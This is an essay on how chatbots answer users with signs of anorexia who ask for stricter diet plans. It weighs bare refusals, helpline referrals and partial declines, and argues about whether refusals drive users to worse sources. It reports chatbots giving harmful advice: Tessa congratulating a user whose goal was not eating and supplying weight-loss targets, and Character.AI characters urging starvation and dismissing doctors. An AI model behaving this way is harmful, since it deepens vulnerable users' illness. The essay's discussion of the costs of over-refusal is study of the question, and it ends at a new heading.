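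A blunt "you should not" made people angrier, left them feeling less free and persuaded them less than a polite suggestion did. The polite version bored some of them. A chatbot that let its real opinion slip and then corrected itself was more persuasive than the blunt version but less persuasive than the polite one.

A refusal such as "I can't help with that" leaves the woman as free to restrict her eating as she was before, so it may provoke less reactance than a lecture on the dangers of anorexia. Telling her "you should call this helpline" is closer to the blunt messages in the experiment. Cox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people were more likely to comply with a direct request when it ended by saying they could refuse. A chatbot could give the number and say that calling is up to her.

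The participants reacted to imaginary choices about things like pizza and garden hoses. Someone who sees restriction as part of who she is has more to defend, so her reactance could be stronger. The experiment can't show whether polite wording would prevent it.

### When the person sees nothing to get help for

A helpline is most useful to someone who wants help and doesn't know where to find it. The woman in the example has asked for something else. If she is in precontemplation, referring her to one means expecting her to act on a problem she hasn't yet considered. She would probably struggle to explain why she was calling, because the reason would be the one thing she feels she is good at.

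The referral may also sound like an accusation, because she hasn't mentioned an illness and the chatbot suggests she has one by naming an eating disorder helpline. If she denies it, the conversation becomes an argument over labels, which the first aid guidelines advise friends to avoid.

If she already believes that nobody understands what restricting food does for her, a redirect may seem to confirm it, because it ignores what she said about herself. This reaction is plausible because patients in the English interviews about compulsory treatment resented being dismissed more than being restricted. But those patients were talking about parents and professionals, and none of the chatbot studies above tested for this reaction in people with anorexia.

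Ajmani and Nguyen (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected 53 accounts from people who had used AI in a mental health crisis. Some turned to it because they lacked access to a professional, and others because they were afraid of burdening someone. A helpline may suit a person who is afraid of being a burden, particularly if the chatbot explains that the staff are there to take such calls. It does less for someone who is already on a waiting list for treatment.

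Worries about privacy can also put people off helplines. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed avoided 988, the American suicide and crisis line, because it had checked her location in the past. She was also afraid that a call could bring the police to her home.

None of this is a reason to leave out the helpline number. The wish to recover can come and go within a day, so the woman in the example may want the number an hour after dismissing it. If she is suicidal or has fainted, directing her to urgent help matters more than making her feel understood. Otherwise, the main problem with a redirect is that it contains nothing besides the referral.

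### Whether people follow a referral

None of the refusal studies above counted how many people contacted a service after a chatbot suggested it. As a rough comparison, 15.5% of people in the online questionnaire study had started treatment two months later, though that figure doesn't show how many would have done so anyway. People who fill in a questionnaire about their eating may also be more willing to consider that they have a problem than people who ask for a stricter diet.

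A professional interviewed by Tang and colleagues suggested offering two services and asking which one the person would be more likely to use. This gives the person a choice and starts them thinking about making contact. The technique comes from harm reduction, and the study did not test it in chatbots.

Developers can count the referrals their chatbots make much more easily than they can find out what happened next. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and to report on how they use these procedures. Tang and colleagues worry that such rules encourage standard replies that are easy to defend legally. A company could make every required referral without learning whether anyone found one useful.

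### NEDA's helpline and Tessa

A referral also depends on someone being there to answer. KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* reports that NEDA closed its helpline in May 2023 after more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people had used it the year before. Five or six paid staff and two supervisors ran the service with 90 to 165 volunteers.

Demand for NEDA's helpline had more than doubled during the pandemic, and more of the people contacting it were in crisis. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and replies to messages could take six to 11 days. Referrals from a chatbot could easily have added to this backlog. According to Ni and Yang, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025. If one in 10,000 of them had contacted a helpline the size of NEDA's, it would have received about as many people in a week as NEDA's had in a year.

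Managers told volunteers that crisis calls were increasing the charity's legal liability and insurance costs. The managers described the helpline as "a referral center and information provider", not a crisis line. So when a chatbot referred someone to the helpline, it was sending them to a service that mainly referred people elsewhere.

Katy Meta, a student volunteer, said that many people returned to the helpline several times because they had nobody else to talk to. One girl, who said she was 11, had told her parents about her eating disorder, and they had replied that they didn't believe in eating disorders. She was also suicidal. The helpline gave her someone who believed her, but it was hard for a volunteer without crisis training to help her.

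In March 2023 the paid staff told NEDA that they had formed a union. Four days after they told NEDA that their vote had been certified, they learned that they would lose their jobs. NEDA denied that the two were connected, but former staff told Gizmodo that the charity had retaliated against them. In a recording of the call with staff, the board chair spoke of a "transition to Tessa", a chatbot already on the charity's website. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said that Tessa was never meant to replace the helpline, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*.

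Tessa was a poor substitute for a helpline because Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and her team had designed it as a scripted course on body image lasting several weeks. They wanted to reach people with eating disorders who never get treatment. In one study, college students who used Tessa had larger reductions in their worries about weight and shape than a control group, both three and six months later. That result supports the structured course, but it does not show that the chatbot could answer a distressed person who wanted to talk. When Gizmodo typed "I hate my body", Tessa failed to respond.

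Fixed replies did not make Tessa safe either. In a study by its designers, Tessa asked a user to set a small goal for healthy eating, and when the user's goal was to not eat, it congratulated them. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating disorder charity, sent in screenshots of Tessa telling her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Cass, the company that operated Tessa, quickly removed the wording and said it had been scripted. Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it.

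In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had been ill with an eating disorder for years, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon gave her advice on losing weight, including numerical targets. She posted about the exchange online, and NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a week after announcing that it would replace the helpline staff (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use*). More than 2,500 people had used Tessa by then, Thompson said in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2023).

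NEDA blamed Cass for adding generative AI without its knowledge. Cass said the change was part of a system upgrade the previous year and was covered by NEDA's contract. Whoever was right, the case supports caution about letting a chatbot talk freely about food, since even one that specialists had designed for this purpose gave diet advice. It does not show that refusing would have served Tessa's users well, because many had come to the website for support that a refusal would not have given them.

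By the start of June 2023, NEDA no longer had a helpline or a chatbot, although it still offered a screening questionnaire and a map of services. A language model trained on older web pages could have kept recommending the helpline after it closed. Developers therefore need to check that each service a chatbot recommends is still open, where it operates and whether it can respond at the time of the conversation, because a person who is given only a phone number gets no help if nobody answers.

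## Whether refusal sends people to worse sources

If the chatbot refuses to write the stricter plan, the woman in the example may still get one elsewhere. She may struggle to reach a helpline, but she can ask for a diet in many other places. If those places are more dangerous than the chatbot, a developer might conclude that the chatbot should write the plan, perhaps with a warning and a suggestion to see a doctor.

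This is an argument from displacement, which means a person's move to another source after the first one refuses her. It has four premises:

1. Refusing makes some users leave.
2. Those users get what they wanted from another source.
3. The other source harms them more than the chatbot's help would have.
4. This extra harm outweighs the harm that refusing prevents in the users who stay.

After a refusal, the person could turn to a pro-anorexia community, an open-weight model, or the same chatbot if a jailbreak works. The argument that refusal sends people to worse sources needs all four premises, and researchers have only partly tested them.

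### Whether people leave after a refusal

The best measurement comes from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, who looked for natural experiments in existing chat logs. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers an almost identical one. Kireyev compared what users did next in each case to estimate the effect of the refusal, separately from any difference between people who ask risky questions and people who don't.

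He applied the method to 15 models in two public collections of conversations. For about half of the models he could measure precisely, a refusal lowered later engagement by 3 to 17 percentage points. For the rest, he found no clear effect. For one of these, users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, which he traced to persistent users retrying the same request.

Refusals drive some users away, but probably a minority. The conversations were not specifically about eating disorders, though, and someone who wanted help with a rude limerick has little reason to look elsewhere. The woman in the example may care far more about getting an answer, which could make her quicker to leave or more determined to try again. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants also rated bare refusals lowest on a group of measures that included willingness to use the chatbot in future, but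 they were playing a role.

Chat logs end when the user leaves, so they can't show whether she then opened another chatbot, joined a forum or gave up. No published study seems to have tracked what people with eating disorders used next after a chatbot refused them, so it isn't known how often refusal sends them elsewhere.

### What happened when platforms banned the content

The closest evidence on where people go comes from internet companies' attempts to remove pro-anorexia content. AOL and Yahoo began these attempts in 2001. Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr announced restrictions in 2012, and Reddit banned several forums in 2018.

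After Instagram blocked searches for some pro-eating disorder tags, many users stayed on the platform and altered the tags' spelling to keep finding each other. Chancellor and colleagues (2016), in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that the spellings became more complicated over time. Participation and support were 15% to 30% higher under the altered tags, and the posts there contained more about self-harm. People with a passing interest were probably less likely to learn the new spellings, which would leave the most committed members using them, so the ban did not necessarily make anyone more extreme.

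New members did learn the altered spellings, however. In *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) found that newcomers drove the change by adopting the most heavily altered spellings as they joined. Distinctive spelling also helps people feel part of a group, so avoiding the ban may not have been its only purpose.

In *Beyond the hashtag*, Gerrard (2018) looked for pro-eating disorder accounts on Instagram and Tumblr and found that only 779 of 2,612 posts had any tags. The tag bans may not explain the low number, because she had no figures from before them and had deliberately searched in ways that didn't depend on tags. Once she had browsed, saved or followed such content, the platforms began to recommend more of it, and Pinterest emailed it to her almost daily, so people already in these networks hardly needed to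 search. Gerrard therefore suspects that blocking tags is meant to protect newcomers more than existing members.

Other users moved to new sites. The French sociologist Antonio Casilli calls this the "toothpaste tube effect", because squeezing content out of one service pushes it into another. In *Banning pro-ana websites?*, he cites Tumblr bloggers who regrouped on Pinterest soon after Tumblr announced its ban. He adds that bans can multiply the material, since bloggers make spare copies in case a host deletes their work.

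In *Online networks of eating-disorder websites*, Casilli, Pailler and Tubaro (2013) mapped French blogs and forums on eating disorders twice, finding 559 sites in March 2010 and 593 in March 2012. Only 296 sites appeared on both maps. By 2012 the sites had formed dense clusters with fewer links between them, so health information that reached one cluster was less likely to spread to the others. The researchers concluded that censorship makes these communities harder for doctors, families and charities to reach.

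Two maps are weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers did not compare the network with one that faced no pressure, and blogs appear and disappear for many reasons. Casilli calls the counts "crude approximations". He and Tubaro also campaigned against a French ban until lawmakers dropped it, according to his research institute, i3. The maps do show that the network did not shrink during two years of public and commercial pressure.

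*Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation* (Feuston, Taylor and Piper, 2020) provides more direct accounts of displacement. The researchers observed eating disorder communities online for two years and interviewed 20 adults who had lost posts, accounts or whole communities to moderation. After Reddit's 2018 bans, they watched former members join other communities. One interviewee, Sasha (a pseudonym), opened a new Instagram account "instantly", although her posts there were "not as intense". Another, Marie, said a ban "isn't gonna make me stop having an eating disorder."

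Some communities recovered less easily. After Reddit put one forum behind a warning screen and removed it from searches, new subscriptions and activity stopped, according to the woman who had revived it. Feuston and colleagues recruited partly through online communities, so they were more likely to meet people who had regrouped than people who had given up.

Moderation can also change the communities that remain. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared Twitter (now X), which moderated this content lightly, with the stricter TikTok and Reddit, using 2.6 million tweets, nearly 15,000 TikTok videos and about 400,000 Reddit posts and comments. On Twitter, users in pro-anorexia groups mostly shared each other's posts, and their tags were linked to tags about self-harm and suicide. Discussion on TikTok and Reddit focused more on recovery and was better connected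 to other subjects. Even misspelled tags on TikTok, which users may have altered to avoid moderation, led to videos about recovery.

This looks like good evidence for moderation, but Lerman and colleagues compared platforms without following individuals between them, so they can't rule out displacement. If people banned from Reddit moved to Twitter, Reddit would look healthier and Twitter worse even though nobody had changed. The results are also hard to reconcile with the French maps, because Lerman's team found closed groups where moderation was weak, while the French team found them forming under pressure to censor. To settle the matter, researchers would have to track the same people before and after a ban and compare them with similar people whose platform had not changed its rules.

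A ban differs from a chatbot's refusal in ways that affect how many people leave. Someone who loses an account or a forum may lose friends, a diary and advice for hard days, and she can follow other members to a new site. After a refusal, the woman in the example can still use the chatbot for everything else, but she can put her question to another one in seconds. The platform studies show that determined people find each other again after a ban, but they do not give a percentage that a developer could apply to refusals.

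### Whether the other sources are worse

Pro-anorexia communities can do a great deal of harm. Lerman and colleagues describe members who share advice on losing weight and hiding it, compete with each other, hold each other to their goals and pair up to get through periods of restriction. Other members could notice if the woman stopped following a plan and keep urging her on, which a written plan alone can't do.

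A community can also make the illness matter more to her. Lerman and colleagues compare this to radicalisation, in which someone who feels insignificant finds a group that offers a purpose, a story that justifies extreme behaviour, and people who confirm that story. A woman who thinks restricting food is her only talent could find all of this in a group that admires restricting.

People also go to these communities for company. According to the abstract of *“Pro” Ana?*, a short article by the sociologist Paola Tubaro, users are asking for extra support and do not reject ordinary ideas about health. Casilli and colleagues found that some sites support members as they move into treatment and recovery. Marie, in the interviews, wanted somewhere to talk about a disorder she was not ready to get help for. Another interviewee, Dani, became depressed when a ban cut her off from people who told her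 she wasn't alone.

In the eating disorder communities that Lerman and colleagues studied on Twitter and Reddit, original posts contained more sadness, anger and fear than posts elsewhere, and the replies contained more love and joy. The researchers take this as a sign of emotional support. But their software did not identify what the replies encouraged, so "We love you, please eat something" and "we love you, keep going" might score much the same.

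It is uncertain whether the average user would be worse off in a forum than with a compliant chatbot. Lerman and colleagues say they have no evidence that joining these conversations causes eating disorders or makes them worse, although they argue that such communities normalise disordered eating and may delay recovery. A forum may encourage restriction more than a chatbot would, but it may also include people who have recovered or who notice when a member stops posting.

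Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, lets users create characters for others to talk to. The commentary in Psychiatric Times, citing a November 2024 article in Futurism, describes dozens of characters there that promoted anorexia, often while posing as wellness or weight-loss coaches. They recommended starvation diets and discouraged professional help. One said that doctors know nothing about eating disorders and added, "I can fix you, you just have to trust me."

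A character like this is available at any hour, like a mainstream chatbot, and promotes the illness, like some forum members. It is the best example of a source that would be worse than a cautious assistant's plan. The company may have removed those characters since 2024, but users can create new ones. The commentary gives no evidence that people found the characters because another chatbot had refused to help.

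Open-weight models are easier to compare with an ordinary chatbot. Those that Wang and colleagues tested refused only 0.04% of the time, so a user who moves to one will almost certainly get a reply, though it may still be fairly careful. When a question came with a biography, the average safety score was 68% for Qwen, 80% for Gemma and 83% for GLM, where 100% means low risk for every kind of harm. Someone could alter such a model to encourage restriction, making it resemble the characters on Character.AI. But if an unaltered model writes the same plan the first chatbot would have written, moving to it has done the woman no extra harm.

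### How many people would have to leave

An invented example shows how these uncertainties combine. Suppose a user suffers 6 units of harm if the chatbot gives her the plan she asks for, 10 if it refuses and she goes to a worse source, and 2 if it refuses and she stays in the conversation without a plan. The 2 units are for the restricting she would do anyway.

If a share q of users leave for the worse source, the average harm from refusing is

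10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q.

Refusing does less harm than helping when this is below 6, so when q is below 0.5. In general, the share who leave has to be smaller than

(harm if helped − harm if she stays) / (harm elsewhere − harm if she stays),

which here is (6 − 2)/(10 − 2). Refusing is the less harmful choice if fewer than half of the users leave, and helping is if more than half do.

The answer depends heavily on the numbers:

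| Situation | Harm if helped | Harm elsewhere | Harm if she stays without the plan | Refusing does less harm if fewer than this share leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 6 | 10 | 2 | 50% |
| The other source is only slightly worse | 6 | 7 | 2 | 80% |
| The other source is far worse | 6 | 18 | 2 | 25% |
| The refusal itself hurts her | 6 | 10 | 4 | 33% |

If the other source were no worse than the chatbot, refusing could not do more harm than helping even if everyone left.

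Kireyev's largest estimate, 17 percentage points, is below every threshold in the table. This is mildly reassuring, and some people who left in his data probably did not go anywhere harmful. But people who want to keep an eating disorder may leave more often than the average user, and those who stay with the chatbot can also visit a forum.

The calculation also treats all users as alike. Those who leave may be the most ill, and so the most likely to come to serious harm elsewhere. The last premise could then hold even if only a small minority left. A developer would need to know how ill the people who leave are, as well as how many leave.

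### People who already use several sources

Many people probably use both chatbots and forums from the start, whereas the argument depends on people turning to a forum only when a chatbot refuses. Gerrard's experience suggests that they may not need to search for pro-anorexia content, because platforms recommend it to anyone who has shown an interest in it.

Only the people who go to a worse source because of the refusal count against it. Suppose that 40 of every 100 users already visit a harmful forum and will keep doing so whatever the chatbot replies, and that a refusal sends another 20 there. A survey after a refusal would find 60 of the 100 on the forum, which is above the 50% threshold and seems to favour helping. But refusing still does less harm, because it moves only 20 people. With the harms from the starting example, the total is 680 units if the chatbot refuses (60 × 10 + 40 ×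 2) and 760 if it helps (40 × 10 + 60 × 6).

This assumes that the chatbot's plan has no further effect on people already on the forum. If the plan leads them to restrict more strictly, helping is even worse. Helping could be better if the chatbot's plan replaced a more dangerous one, but nobody has shown that users make that swap.

### The effect of making it harder

Some people who leave after a refusal will never reach a worse source, because finding a forum and gaining its members' trust both take effort. The Reddit forum stopped growing once it was behind a warning screen, which suggests that even a small obstacle puts people off, especially first-time visitors.

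If 60 of the 100 users in the starting example left but half of them gave up looking, only 30 would reach the worse source. Refusing would then cause 440 units of harm in total, compared with 600 from helping. This assumes that those who gave up are no worse off than those who stayed, which may be too optimistic if the refusal upset them.

Delay could matter particularly in anorexia, because motivation can change within an hour. Someone who gets a plan immediately can start it at the next meal, but having to search for one gives her time to feel differently about it. This effect will be small for someone who already belongs to a pro-anorexia community and has its advice on her phone.

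A chatbot's developer also sets one policy for all its users. Many people who would ask a familiar assistant for a strict diet would never look for a forum about anorexia. If the assistant complies to keep determined users away from such forums, it also gives strict diet plans to people who would not otherwise have got one.

### What a mainstream assistant's approval adds

The same plan may do more harm when it comes from a chatbot that the woman also uses for work and everyday questions, because she may take it as neutral approval. Psychiatric Times reports that in the ten-day study of a chatbot for eating disorders, none of the 26 patients questioned any of the chatbot's mistakes.

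Advice from a pro-anorexia forum is easier to discount than the same advice from an ordinary assistant, because the forum's members are obviously attached to the illness. The woman may know this even while she follows their advice. An assistant that gives her the same plan makes restricting look like any other project it helps with. If it declines, at least one source she trusts has not endorsed what the forum tells her.

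In the invented example, this makes being helped more harmful. If the harm rose from 6 to 7, the threshold would rise from 50% to about 63%, so refusing would still be less harmful even if somewhat more users left. The size of the effect is a guess, because no study has compared how people respond to the same diet plan from a forum and from a chatbot.

### Whether someone else would do it anyway

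Even if better data showed that refusals do more harm than good because so many people turn to worse sources, the developer would still have to decide whether that justified having the chatbot write the plan.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar choice in 1973. In his example, a laboratory offers a job to George, a chemist who needs work but opposes the chemical and biological weapons he would help develop. If George turns the job down, a keener chemist will take it and get more done. Accepting seems right if only the results matter. Williams objected that this ignores each person's special responsibility for what he does himself, rather than for what other people do.

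Williams's concern for George's integrity may not apply to a company, which is not a person with convictions, but a company is still responsible for its own actions. If the woman followed a plan from the developer's chatbot and collapsed, the developer could not excuse itself by pointing out that a forum would have given her something similar, because any seller of a dangerous product could say the same about competitors.

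The excuse that the woman could get a strict plan elsewhere can also be self-fulfilling. If each developer supplies these plans because the others do, she can get one anywhere, but only because every developer reasoned this way. Open-weight models almost never refuse, which makes it harder for any one company to protect her by declining, but that company's help can still harm her.

Someone who favours writing the plan could object that developers who reason this way care more about staying blameless than about her. This is a serious charge, and it would be fair if a developer knew that refusing would lead to her death and refused anyway. Responsibility for one's own actions should therefore count as a strong reason against writing the plan, but not as an absolute bar. Because the harms here are so uncertain, it favours declining.

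The charge is also fair against a chatbot that refuses to provide the plan and shows no further interest in her. But the displacement argument assumes that refusing ends the conversation. A chatbot that withheld the plan but kept talking might give her less reason to leave.

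## Declining the harmful part while staying in the conversation

For a chatbot answering the woman in the example, a partial decline has five parts:

- stating what it will not provide, and why
- reflecting back what restricting gives her
- asking what restricting costs her, without arguing about the answer
- offering something else that is useful and safe
- mentioning help as something she can take up later

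The refusal should be short and hard to miss. If the chatbot changes the subject instead, she may not realise that it has refused. It should give the harm the plan could do as its reason, not her state of mind.

The reflection and the question about downsides both come from motivational interviewing. The chatbot uses both because reflecting only the benefits would seem like agreeing with her, and asking only about the downsides would make it sound like everyone else who wants her to stop.

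The help a chatbot offers instead has to be something she might want. If every suggestion is about treatment, the chatbot is just redirecting her to a helpline over several messages. It could help her write to a friend, get through a bad evening or prepare for a doctor's appointment about something she does see as a problem.

A reply with all five parts would be long and probably read like a script. But any reply could be the last one she reads, so the refusal and an invitation to talk belong in the first message, and the signs of physical danger should come soon after. No published trial seems to have compared this approach with the alternatives in people with anorexia, so the case for it depends on the evidence for its parts.

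### What developers tell their models

Anthropic gives its chatbot, Claude, a system prompt, which is text placed before a conversation to guide the model's behaviour. The version for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, dated 16 April 2026, covers users who show signs of disordered eating. Claude should not give the user precise guidance on nutrition, diet or exercise for the rest of the conversation, including specific numbers, targets or step-by-step plans. This applies even if the details would support a healthier goal or illustrate the dangers, because they could still encourage disordered eating.

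The rule depends on signs of illness, so it can protect someone who never says she is ill. Claude still has to judge whether pride in restricting counts as a sign. If Claude wrongly applies the rule to a healthy user, it denies her a dangerously strict plan and also withholds ordinary precise advice until she starts a new conversation. Claude therefore needs stronger suspicion to apply the rule than to withhold only the plan.

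It also covers only Anthropic's own website and apps. These prompts don't apply when other companies build products on Claude through the API, so a company that makes a diet app this way has to write its own rule.

Several instructions in the same prompt affect how a refusal comes across. Claude can stay conversational when it declines, and should never decline in bullet points. It should try to ask no more than one question per reply. It should avoid reflecting painful feelings in a way that amplifies them, which is a risk for a method that relies on reflection. If the user wants to end the conversation, Claude should not try to draw out another message.

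The prompt's instruction to treat shorter replies as safer when a conversation "feels risky or off" could work against a partial decline. The instruction makes sense when someone is probing for dangerous details, but it could leave the woman in the example with a curt refusal.

The prompt also directs users to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead of NEDA's helpline, which has closed, so Anthropic has dealt with at least one out-of-date referral. The prompt has included a more general clause against encouraging disordered eating since at least May 2025, when the programmer Simon Willison published notes on it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is broader and covers topics such as human oversight of AI and Claude's own nature.

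OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its counterpart to the constitution, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The new Spec's five central values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, while minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries. These two values conflict in the request for a stricter plan.

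*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. So it could ask the woman what she loses by restricting, but should not tell her that her real self wants to recover.

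Another example in the Spec would need more care if the user had anorexia. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. When he later asks for a chocolate fondant, ChatGPT is supposed to ask one simple question, then place the order if he confirms. In this example, the rule is his considered view and the dessert is a lapse. For someone with anorexia, the rule may come from the illness, and the request for dessert may come from a rare moment of wanting to eat, which even one question could end.

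The Spec is a better guide to what OpenAI intends than to what ChatGPT does. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

OpenAI's safeguards for users under 18 include body image and disordered eating among the areas where models should take extra care. Its published results concentrate on other risks. The changes it reported in October 2025 covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*. By OpenAI's own measures, replies that broke its guidelines in those areas became 65% to 80% less common.

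In a later report, OpenAI tested whether models recognise that earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. A chatbot needs the same ability when someone asks for a diet plan. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. Anthropic's report on user well-being also describes tests of replies about suicide and self-harm, but Anthropic ran them without the system prompt, so they did not test whether the prompt's rule on disordered eating works. None of these results shows how well either company's models would answer the woman in the example.

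### The opening request, one reply at a time

A user writes that restricting is the one thing she is good at and asks for a stricter plan. The chatbot could reply, "I won't write a stricter plan, because eating less could do you real harm. But I noticed you said restricting is the one thing you're good at. What does it do for you on a bad day?"

The refusal comes first so that she knows immediately she won't get the plan. The reply doesn't mention an illness, because one remark is enough reason to ask about it but not to conclude that she is ill. It also leaves out "I'm so worried about you". A friend can say this truthfully, but a chatbot that claims to worry may be inventing a feeling to influence her.

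She answers that it makes her calm, and adds that she isn't thin, so there's no danger. The chatbot replies, "So it calms you when other things don't. But people can get seriously ill from this at any weight. Have you fainted or had any chest pain lately?"

This acknowledges what she values without praising it and corrects the one belief that could delay urgent care. The chatbot doesn't ask what she weighs because that could turn the conversation towards numbers.

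She hasn't fainted, but she sleeps badly and has dropped out of her choir because she is too tired. The chatbot writes, "Restricting gives you some calm, and you've lost the choir. What did you like about singing there?" She brought up the choir herself, so the chatbot doesn't have to argue that she has lost something. Asking what she liked also keeps the reflection from dwelling on the loss.

She gets annoyed and says she didn't come to talk about choir, and that she will ask elsewhere if the chatbot won't write the plan. It replies, "That's your choice, but I still won't write the plan. Whatever plan you follow, you need medical help the same day if you faint, have chest pain, feel confused or struggle to stand up. You can come back and talk either way."

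The chatbot doesn't try to keep her by pleading or offering a milder plan. It also doesn't warn her off other sources, because a warning might make them more interesting. The danger signs are useful wherever she goes. The last sentence matters because someone who has followed a plan from elsewhere may be too ashamed to return to the chatbot that refused her.

Suppose she stays and asks what the chatbot can do for her instead. It replies, "I could help you write to someone from the choir, or work out what to tell a doctor about being so tired and sleeping badly. Would either be useful?" An appointment about sleep would give a doctor the chance to examine her.

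She chooses the message to a choir friend but insists she won't stop restricting. The chatbot helps her write it and adds, "You don't have to decide that tonight. There are helplines for people who aren't sure they want to stop, and I can look for one that's open where you live, now or another time." In its prompt, Anthropic rightly warns against promising that calls are confidential, because policies vary.

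By the end of this invented conversation, the user is still restricting her food and has agreed only to send one message. But the chatbot hasn't helped her eat less, she knows which symptoms are dangerous, and she may hear from a friend. A real user might be less forthcoming.

If she had hinted that she wanted to die, Claude would have addressed that before the choir and the plan. Clinicians usually ask directly about suicide, but Anthropic tells Claude to avoid safety assessment questions when it suspects a crisis, and to state its concern and offer resources. This keeps a chatbot from conducting an assessment it can't follow up, but may also leave the urgency of the danger less clear.

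### Five other users

When a user says she has anorexia and is content with it, the chatbot no longer has to wonder whether she is ill. It can call the illness anorexia, as she does, but it still withholds the plan she asked for. It doesn't need to dispute her contentment or predict that she will change her mind. It could ask whether a doctor is checking her heart and blood, since she can want those checks and still want to keep anorexia.

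A competitive runner who asks for a leaner diet before a race may be healthy. The chatbot could ask whether she would eat more if it made her faster. If running matters most to her, this should be easy to answer. Hesitation might suggest that her weight matters more to her than the race. Nobody seems to have tested this question, so her answer can raise or lower the chatbot's suspicion but can't confirm it or rule it out. If she would gladly eat more, the chatbot can talk about eating enough to train and suggest a sports dietitian. It should still refuse to write a severely restrictive plan, because eating too little harms healthy athletes too.

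Someone in recovery might ask whether tonight's dinner matches her dietitian's plan. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude could not discuss the plan's numbers, which may frustrate her because they come from someone who knows her case. Claude can still encourage her to follow the plan as written, chat about something else while she eats, and leave any changes to the dietitian. If she needs the same reassurance at every meal, giving it could become accommodation. Claude could then point out the pattern and suggest that she raise it at her next appointment.

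If the user says she is 15, the chatbot still refuses the plan but asks sooner which adult she could tell. It shouldn't assume that a parent will get an automatic alert. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, which limits discussion of eating disorders and offers optional alerts to parents who link their accounts. According to the L.A. Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), testers from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute posed as 13- to 17-year-olds on more than a dozen new accounts. They spent up to an hour discussing suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and the parents' accounts received only a handful of alerts.

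Clinical reviewers found much of the advice sound, but many conversations that should have led to a referral to professional help did not. OpenAI disputes the findings, saying most of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active. Even if OpenAI is right about the parental alerts, a girl whose parents never linked their account would still depend on the chatbot to ask her who she could talk to.

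If a user mentions that she fainted this morning, the chatbot should reply much more briefly, telling her that she should see a doctor today and asking whether anyone can take her. A paragraph about what restricting gives her would bury that urgent advice. If she asks for the plan again, the chatbot can decline in a few words and return to how she will get to the doctor.

### Studies of sustained chatbot support

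*Private Yet Social* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is the closest look at people with eating disorders talking to a chatbot over several days. The chatbot, WellnessBot, used GPT-4 and played a supportive mentor. The 26 participants, all women aged 18 to 38, first wrote down their goals, warning signs and ways of coping. If a message contained one of a woman's warning signs, WellnessBot could suggest a way of coping from her own list. At nine each evening it asked how she was getting on, unless they were already chatting.

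The women exchanged an average of six pairs of messages a day with WellnessBot over the ten days and felt that talking to it helped their recovery. Choi and colleagues had warned them that it might give harmful advice and encouraged them to judge its replies critically, but none of them questioned its unsuitable replies. This is further reason to doubt that a disclaimer protects people from the advice that follows it.

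Only four of the 26 participants had anorexia, while sixteen had bulimia and six had binge eating disorder. The researchers recruited them through online support communities and required them to identify themselves as having an eating disorder, so the study left out anyone who did not think she was ill. They also reviewed every participant's goals, and one woman removed a weight-loss goal at their request. The researchers had good ethical reasons for this, but they removed in advance the kind of request that calls for a partial decline.

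Two of the researchers monitored the chats daily so they could step in if WellnessBot produced anything life-threatening or encouraged self-harm. They saw nothing of the kind, but users of commercial chatbots don't usually have a researcher monitoring their chats. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether WellnessBot made anyone's illness better or worse.

There is stronger evidence for Therabot, a chatbot designed to provide therapy. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) summarises a trial by Heinz and colleagues in adults with significant depression or anxiety, or a raised risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms fell more in those who used the chatbot than in those on a waiting list.

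This trial makes it plausible that a chatbot can help people who are worried about food or their bodies, but its participants were at raised risk of an eating disorder, which is not the same as having anorexia. They volunteered to try a therapy chatbot, so they presumably wanted some kind of help, while the woman in the example wants a diet. Because the comparison group was on a waiting list, it is also unclear how much of the benefit came from regular attention of any kind. Before relying on this trial for anorexia, a developer would need separate results for people with the diagnosis, including those who were severely underweight or suicidal. A trial that excluded such people for their own safety would provide little evidence about how a chatbot should respond to them.

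### Whether staying in the conversation could do harm

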